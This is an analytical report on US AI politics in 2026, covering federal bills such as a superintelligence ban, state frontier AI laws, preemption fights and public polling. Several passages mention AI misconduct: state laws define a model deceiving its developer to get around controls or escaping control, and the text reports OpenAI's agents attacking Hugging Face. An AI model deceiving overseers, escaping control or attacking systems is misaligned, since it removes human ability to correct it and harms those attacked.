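Under Sanders and Casar's bill, company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors compare these prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. Companies could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a legal action that permanently dissolves a company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

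#### The case for the bill and the replies

The sponsors argue that the law would only hold developers to their own promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their models became too capable for their safeguards. Casar added that companies in no other industry set safety limits according to their own tolerance for risk. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the industry's present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

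The sponsors overstate their argument that the companies broke their promises. Each company had promised to stop if it judged its own safeguards inadequate, while the bill would stop all of them regardless of their safeguards. OpenAI also paused some of its training that summer. Casar's second argument is harder to rebut, because the companies made the rules, judged whether they had followed them, and could change them.

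Opponents disagree about what is wrong with the bill. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice lower costs for families and medical advances. The AI researcher Gary Marcus is more sympathetic. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps even for years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China on AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for something more measured.

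The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls to hinder the development of superintelligence in other countries, but the American pause would take effect whether or not these were in place. Whether this is reckless depends on how quickly China could catch up and whether an American pause would make the Chinese government more willing to negotiate, and neither side can prove its answer to these questions.

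### Hawley's bills with Democrats

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has proposed stricter AI rules than Biden imposed. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department has long experience testing dangerous technology in secret because it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

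The bill uses Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* points out that the bill also counts publishing an open-source model as a release. This matters because a developer can withdraw a model that customers use through its website but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires only participation. It sets no score that a model must reach and leaves permanent standards to a later law. The Energy Department would have to propose those standards to Congress, along with options for preventing or managing superintelligence. The Republican senator's bill names nationalization, which forecasters were debating as a remote prospect, as one possible option.

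Hawley has also worked with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, on a bill that would let people sue AI developers under the same principles as makers of other defective products. Durbin is retiring, so the bill will need a new Democratic sponsor.

He is mainly interested in the power of large technology companies, and has also sponsored bills on AI companions for children and on layoffs. This makes him a reliable partner for Democrats on several subjects, but his positions are a less useful guide to what other Republicans will accept.

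### The Senate talks on catastrophic risk

A narrower bill came closest to winning support from the leaders of both parties. Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, negotiated with Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. According to Basu, Klobuchar also partnered with Thune, the Republican majority leader, on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report the results.

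Thune and Klobuchar had already introduced a bill on testing and reporting for high-risk AI in 2023. In December 2024, a bipartisan group of senators that included Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced S. 5616, which aimed to address "extreme risks" from advanced AI while preserving the American lead and leaving room for new companies. Neither bill became law, so the crisis of September 2026 gave senators a reason to return to earlier proposals, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

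The negotiators also discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported on 15 September that the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers were taking such steps.

Unlike a list of required tests, a duty of care applies to dangers that Congress did not think of, and the standard of reasonable care can become stricter as knowledge improves. But a developer cannot be sure in advance what the law requires. The duty's effect also depends on who enforces it. If only the commerce secretary could ask for proof, a secretary who opposed regulation could choose never to ask. If injured people or state governments could sue, enforcement would not depend on the administration, but companies would face many more lawsuits.

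### Why the talks stalled

By 29 September the talks had stalled. According to Everett and Gold, Cruz said the two parties had not yet agreed on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. He called this frustrating.

It had become doubtful that the negotiators would even introduce a bill. The lack of time before the election cannot fully explain this, because although Congress had too few working days to pass a law, senators can introduce a bill on any day they meet. The negotiators must also have disagreed about the bill's contents.

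The negotiators did not say publicly which provisions divided them. The duty of care may have been one, because Republicans generally worry more about lawsuits against business. Another may have been whether federal rules should override state laws, which members had still not settled in December. Trump's opposition probably made compromise less attractive to Republicans, because Thune would have had to ask his party's senators to defy the president weeks before an election. Democrats also had a reason to wait, since they might get better terms if they won. These are inferences from the timing, and the negotiators may have had other reasons.

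Passing a bill was no easier in the House. Basu reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, told NBC he would recall members for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rules that Congress did not understand. He wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies to meet first. A bipartisan group of ten House members had asked their leaders that month to speed up existing AI bills, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports, but the leaders controlled the schedule.

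### Anthropic's draft

While senators were divided, Anthropic wrote its own bill, known as the AEGIS Act, and shared it privately with members of Congress. It builds on a framework the company published in June. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill's contents.

The June framework covered developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. Under the draft, these companies would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to tell the department.

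The government could block a model only if several conditions held:

- The model could foreseeably, and soon, cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.
- The risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department persuades a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

No other federal agency could suspend it. The draft would also override some state laws.

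Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A model could still meet the threshold, because the test is what it might soon do. But this would be hard to prove, because the department would have to convince a judge that an unprecedented event was foreseeable, using evidence that would come largely from the developer and its evaluators.

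Under these rules, the Commerce Department would apparently have had to present its evidence in court before it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June. This would protect every developer from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic in particular from another suspension like that one. It would also prevent officials from acting as quickly as they could with the export letter, which was useful to them because it was fast. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, but a government lawyer still has to prepare the case.

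The draft would greatly increase regulation. It would make testing and incident reporting compulsory, which neither Trump's June order nor his accord with the companies does. Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, it would let nearly all development continue. Hawley's bill falls between the two because it would make government testing a condition of release but would not stop research.

### Divisions among the Democrats

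Nearly all Democrats who have spoken on the subject since September want more regulation, but they disagree about how much. Basu described the party as sharing a sense of urgency but no common doctrine. Barack Obama privately urged Democrats to make AI a top priority, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called a meeting to discuss what to do.

Most of the open supporters of a ban are in the Democratic Party's progressive wing. Casar said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the party's first-day agenda to include a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence, and Casar agreed.

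A second group wants binding safety standards without stopping development. Hickenlooper prioritizes mandatory third-party evaluations, protection against national security threats, and clear rules for holding companies accountable. Manny Rutinel, a newly elected representative from Colorado, wants companies to report critical incidents and undergo independent reviews before major releases, MeriTalk reports. Chris Van Hollen, a senator from Maryland, has demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, also wants an agreement with Beijing on inspections and basic safety standards.

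Democrats who want lighter rules have been quieter. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, has emphasized export controls on chips and training for workers AI might displace. His proposals are compatible with strict safety rules but do not include them. In 2024 a bipartisan working group formed by Chuck Schumer recommended at least $32 billion in federal spending on AI development and safeguards. In November his spokeswoman still promised to keep America "at the forefront of innovation", WFTV reported.

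The next Democratic presidential primary may widen these differences. Possible candidates, including Maryland governor Wes Moore, rushed to publish AI plans in September. Candidates competing for progressive voters have a reason to move towards Sanders's position, while those more worried about the general election or donors in the technology industry have a reason to stay where they are.

### Divisions among the Republicans

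The largest visible group of Republicans shares Trump's emphasis on winning the race with China. Jace Yarbrough, a newly elected representative from Texas, compares AI to the space race and stresses investment and jobs. Johnson similarly argued for caution about new rules, though his call for a summit suggests he thought the companies' warnings had some substance.

Other Republicans distrust the companies more than they distrust regulation. Hawley is investigating what he calls AI's "existential risk", and Marsha Blackburn and Anna Paulina Luna have also pressed for action. They agree with progressive Democrats on some conclusions but lack their confidence in federal agencies, and might be reluctant to create a new cabinet department.

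A third group accepts narrow rules. Cruz generally favours light regulation but has been willing to negotiate on catastrophic risk. Representative Andrew Garbarino of New York wants measures that help defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Jay Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran have each worked on an AI bill with a Democrat.

The parties have agreed most easily on narrower harms. A February list of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) includes one from Klobuchar and a Republican, Shelley Moore Capito, to combat AI scams. Another, by a Democrat and a Republican in the House, would require federal officials to disclose AI-generated content in their publications. Members of both parties can write AI legislation together, but these bills would place almost no burden on frontier developers.

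A member's party only roughly predicts his or her views on AI. Hawley, a Republican, would regulate developers more strictly than many Democrats would. Party has had more influence on which proposals reach a vote. Republican leaders kept a broad AI bill off the House schedule in September, and from January Democrats will set the schedule in both chambers.

### The session after the election

Cruz had said that a committee could vote between the election and the start of the new Congress. Democrats soon had little reason to hurry, because they would gain control of every committee in January. Much of their discussion in November was about who would lead them and how they would organize their work on the subject.

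Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement in the leadership contest and asked both Schumer and Van Hollen for a "day one plan for responsible regulation". He told them that Democrats had a two-year audition before the presidential election and had to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He also wanted a select committee on AI. Senator Gallego of Arizona had already proposed a bipartisan one with subpoena power.

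Van Hollen supported a joint House-Senate committee because AI affects so many subjects. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, said he needed to see the details. Even Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health, education and labor, did not immediately endorse the idea. A select committee could hold hearings at once, but the resolution creating it would have to specify whether it could write legislation or only investigate. The select committee was meant to remedy the slowness of the existing committees, but if it could only investigate, its recommendations would still have to pass through them.

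Schumer defeated Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot on 1 December (Smith and Worcester, 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026) reports that Van Hollen expected little disagreement about the first hundred days and clearer differences in the 631 days after that. AI was a small part of the contest, but the result affects AI policy because Van Hollen had supported a separate committee and an end to the filibuster.

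Schumer's office says he has worked with incoming committee chairs on "an ambitious AI agenda" and wants comprehensive legislation on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers. In the House, three Democrats started an AI Safety and Innovation caucus in November. But AI will compete with other promises. HeadTopics' *Schumer Reelected Senate Democratic Leader, Defeats Van Hollen Challenge* (2026) describes a plan for the first hundred days that prioritizes health care and reversing tariffs. After the vote, Schumer summarized the agenda as "costs, chaos, corruption".

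He also said that Democrats would act without Republicans if they had to, and named reconciliation as one way to do so. Budget rules would probably keep a ban or a duty of care out of such a bill. Money for government testing would be easier to include, and the sums are tiny by the standards of a budget bill. But the president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other.

### How many Republican votes a bill needs

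Democrats gained nine Senate seats, but they cannot count on all 56 of their senators for every proposal. Many of the new senators are moderates from Republican-leaning states, according to WPXI's *The Latest*, which names Adam Hamilton of Kansas and Talarico of Texas. For each Democrat who votes no, a proposal needs one more Republican vote.

| Democratic senators who vote no | Republicans needed to pass a bill (51 votes) | Republicans needed to end debate (60 votes) | Republicans needed to override a veto (67 votes) |
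|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 5 | 0 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 21 |

The table assumes that all 100 senators vote. Absences make it easier to override a veto, which takes two-thirds of those voting, but not to end debate, which takes three-fifths of the whole Senate. Republicans who dislike a veto still cannot help much by staying away, because 16 of them would have to be absent if every Democrat voted to override and no Republican did.

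House Democrats can pass a bill without Republican votes even if about 40 of their own members oppose it. To override a veto, they would need 28 to 30 Republicans if every member votes, depending on the two Louisiana runoffs. That is about one in six House Republicans, compared with one in four Senate Republicans.

Amram counts 42 senators and 120 representatives who have taken catastrophic risk seriously. Even if all of them supported the same bill, it would be 18 votes short of ending debate in the Senate and 98 short of a majority in the House. Sponsors will therefore need support from colleagues who care more about other issues, such as jobs, children or cyberattacks.

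These numbers make narrow bills more likely to pass. Even if every Democrat supported the Sanders and Casar ban, it would need at least four Republicans to vote against Trump's wishes, and 11 to override a veto. A bill that Cruz and Thune had helped to write would probably win four Republican votes easily. It would then depend on Trump, who said after Schumer's victory that Democrats "want to make deals, and we want to make deals too", though he mentioned health care rather than AI.

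Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defense bill in January 2021. He had objected partly because the bill did not repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits. The House voted 322–87 to override and the Senate 81–13, because members of both parties were unwilling to let the defense bill fail. Democrats could attach AI testing or incident reporting requirements to such a bill, so that Trump could block them only by vetoing the whole bill. The new Congress's first defense bill would normally pass in December 2027, about 17 months after the attack on Hugging Face.

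## State laws and the dispute over federal preemption

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, but Congress has not. Democrats control both legislative chambers and the governorship in all three states. During the 2026 sessions, Republicans had full control of 23 states and Democrats of 16, so the states are better evidence than Washington of what each party does when the other cannot stop it.

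### California's veto and its later laws

California's Democratic governor vetoed the first serious attempt at a state law on advanced AI, SB 1047, which the legislature had passed in August 2024 by roughly three to one in each chamber. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump, supported it.

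Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size, without enough regard for whether people used the model in a high-risk setting. This objection is good where harm depends on how people use a model, as in hiring or medicine, but weaker for loss of control or help with weapons, where the danger comes from what the model can do. Newsom also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he had more to lose than other governors if they left.

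A year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and the law has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 will require auditors who check compliance with state law to register from 2029. SB 813 lets the state give some of them a higher, voluntary credential. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but an audit may help a company that is sued, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed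 them because national and international standards were still developing.

Lawmakers had finished work on both bills before Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed Congress that month, so his warning cannot have prompted them. It may have influenced Newsom, who on 18 September ordered officials to carry out parts of the two laws about a year early. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing evaluators inside AI companies and on a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can cancel the order.

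### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

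The final version, signed in March 2026, has no such ban and largely follows California's law. It also replaces a threshold based on training costs with California's two groups of developers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). But it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Officials may therefore be able to update some requirements without another vote.

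Illinois went further when Governor JB Pritzker, another Democrat, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, and finds that Illinois legislators generally chose the stricter provision where California's and New York's laws differed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
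|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
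| Votes | Democrats hold over two-thirds of both chambers | Senate 58–1 on the final version | Senate 52–5; House 110–0 |

Republicans in New York and Illinois mostly voted for these laws. The vote count in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) implies that at least 17 Republican senators supported the New York bill, because Democrats had at most 41 senators. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the only opponents in Illinois were five Republican senators. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, among the bill's sponsors.

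Senate Republicans had first obtained amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications and protected companies' confidential information, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic also made it easier for a business-friendly party to vote for the bill. Still, Republicans could not have stopped either law. Their votes show that they could accept such a law, but not that they would have put one on the agenda themselves.

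### What the laws leave out

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as Anthropic's draft federal bill: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must result from a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

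A company must report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California's definition is nearly the same and was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Since the attack injured nobody, it is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report it. Newsom's September order asked experts whether the state should extend reporting to loss-of-control events, which suggests he saw the gap too.

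The Illinois audits have a similar weakness. An auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that a company could follow its plan and still release something risky. TechNet, an industry group, worried that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Both objections reflect the lack of an agreed test for a safe model. The company can also remove what it considers secret from the audit report before the state sees it.

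The largest fine, $3 million for a repeat violation, is at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers may care more about the public reports than about the fines, because customers and investors in every state can read the reports.

### Republican states

Utah came closest to a Republican version of the Democratic states' laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286 for the 2026 session. It had the same computing and revenue thresholds as those laws. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. It would also have required child protection plans for large chatbots.

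Fiefia's AI bill passed a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator in the June primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not prevent his victory, though the primary was not a referendum on the issue. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

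Texas passed a general AI law in June 2025, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. It forbids people to build or use AI intending to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce sexual images of children. Because these prohibitions require intent, they would not cover a developer that lost control of a model by accident. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed AI legislation in December 2025 that focused on children's use of chatbots, imitations of real people, and data centers. Republican states have been willing to regulate AI, but mainly to prevent harms that voters already recognize.

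### From the Senate vote to Trump's order

Preemption means a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into their main tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz championed a Senate version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the moratorium, and Josh Hawley opposed it in the Senate.

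Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions. She withdrew her support because she thought it would still endanger protections for children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

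The margin exaggerates how many senators wanted to protect state laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once his compromise with Blackburn had failed. The moratorium also offered no federal safety rules in return, so we cannot infer from the vote how many senators would accept preemption in a bill that included them.

Trump tried another route on 11 December 2025, when he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It could not cancel the laws, as DeSantis said publicly before Trump signed it and as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued since. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. By June 2026 states were increasingly passing AI rules despite the order,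 according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Federal pressure may have had more effect in Colorado, although the state's law addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring rather than catastrophe. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to consumers. But lawmakers had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits were not the only reason to rewrite it.

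In July the Federal Trade Commission went further and sought comments on a statement that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Preemption in the 2026 bills

Congress can override state laws. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft with a three-year preemption clause (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the clause. They warned that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

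Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children and set rules for businesses that use AI.

The Senate draft that Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar discussed in September would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators published no text, so its exact reach is unknown. Anthropic's private draft has a preemption clause much like the FRONTIER Act's, covering state rules on disclosure, audits and critical incidents, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee,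 released an outline on 7 October that did not address the differences between state laws. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* called this omission regrettable.

After the election, Democrats had less need to give the industry what it wanted. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could be stricter. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Illinois would probably lose its annual audits under the July text but could keep them under a federal floor. A court might still have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one respect and weaker in another counts as more protective.

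### The case for one national rule and the replies

Companies that operate nationwide do not want to follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel on 1 December that the cost falls especially hard on small businesses, and that some services might leave states where compliance becomes too difficult. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI.

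This argument has some force against rules for ordinary businesses that use AI, but much less against the frontier laws, which are nearly identical and apply most of their duties only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule. OpenAI told Illinois senators in April that the federal government was best placed to lead because it has the resources and expertise, but that aligned state laws could help create a national approach.

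A better argument for federal rules is that the federal government has more expertise. A state emergency agency cannot easily evaluate whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and classified intelligence about foreign threats goes to federal officials. Fiefia accepts part of this argument and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while states kept control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He wants states to act now because Congress has not.

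He also objects to a three-year freeze because, as he told the panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of the tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time (nine doublings). During the freeze, a state could not respond to a danger that Congress had failed to foresee, even if Congress was deadlocked. A coalition that included Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked senators to set a strong federal floor rather than replace state laws with weaker federal standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

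The Republicans who defended the states did so for different reasons. The governors wanted to keep their powers, Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians, and Hawley distrusts technology companies. Some of them might accept preemption if the federal law were strong enough or exempted the issues they care about. Most Democrats resist weakening the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but Klobuchar and Trahan were willing to negotiate over preemption.

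### How well party control predicts a law

All three frontier AI laws come from states that Democrats control, although Republicans control more states. But 13 of the 16 Democratic states had no such law, so Democratic control is far from enough to produce one. New York and Illinois also modelled their laws partly on California's, so the three laws are not independent evidence.

Where AI companies are based helps explain how strict the state laws are. California has the most power over these companies but also the most to lose if they leave, and its governor rejected the strictest bill. Illinois, which has much less of the industry, added the audits. But location does not explain why Illinois passed a law and Utah did not, since neither is a major base for frontier developers.

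Governors' interests matter too. Newsom and Hochul both secured weaker laws than their Democratic legislatures wanted, as one might expect from governors of states with large technology industries. By 2026 developers supported disclosure laws, so signing one was less likely to start a fight with them. Signing also gave Democratic governors a chance to criticize Trump. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". Republican governors had no similar reason to sign, and could expect the White House to object.

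In Utah, the clearest Republican case, pressure from Trump's administration mattered more than hostility among Republican legislators. A Utah House committee had approved HB 286 without dissent, and most Illinois Republicans voted for a stricter law. Under a president who favoured regulation, more Republican states might pass such laws. Party control probably affects whether a frontier law reaches a governor's desk, but it doesn't reliably predict how strict the law will be.

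The 2027 sessions will provide more evidence on how much party control matters. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November. If few of those states pass frontier AI laws, party control will look less important. Utah will again have a Republican legislature, and Fiefia will introduce his bill there as a senator while Trump is still president.

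## Voters, party loyalty and campaign money

Large majorities of Democratic and Republican voters want the government to keep AI under human control, but few trust either party to do it. Party leaders could still turn AI safety into one party's cause. Millions of voters might then oppose a government's attempt to restrain a developer close to AGI simply because the other party was in power.

### The polls of autumn 2026

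Several pollsters questioned Americans in the second half of September, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. The AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for each party.

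Supporters of the two parties agreed much more about aims. About 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats put more on the environment.

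In an online poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults directly about extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by how respondents voted in 2024.

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly wipe out humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk that it will | 20% | 17% | 26% |
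| Moderate risk that it will | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| Don't know about a pause | 22% | 16% | 13% |

61% of Trump voters and 72% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk. Yet Trump voters were almost evenly divided on a pause, so many of them must see the danger and still want development to continue. The 17% who called extinction almost certain are hard to take literally. They answered the week Coxon's warning was in the news, and some people pick the most dramatic option in any online survey.

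CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The preference for slowing AI seems to conflict with Politico's result, since a pause is a temporary stop. But CBS offered a middle option, and many people who would choose "pause" over "continue" may want slower, safer development. In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, which supports this reading. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but it paired most proposals with the strongest objection to them, so respondents were less likely to agree automatically.

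Neither party has yet won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more. Polls that found an advantage disagreed about which party had it. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican edge in a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September. A week later, *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (Rasmussen Reports) reported a significant Democratic edge.

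Some of the confusion comes from the answers that polls offer. In April, Fox News (2026) found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, and hardly anyone chose neither. A few weeks earlier, NBC News let voters reject both parties, and 20% chose the Republicans, 19% the Democrats and 33% neither, according to Particle.news' *NBC Poll*.

### Whether the parties have moved apart

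From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. The Blaze's *Progressives and conservatives have competing visions for technology's future* describes an early AI Policy Institute poll, from before the 2024 election, that found Republicans more suspicious of AI but Democrats more eager to regulate it.

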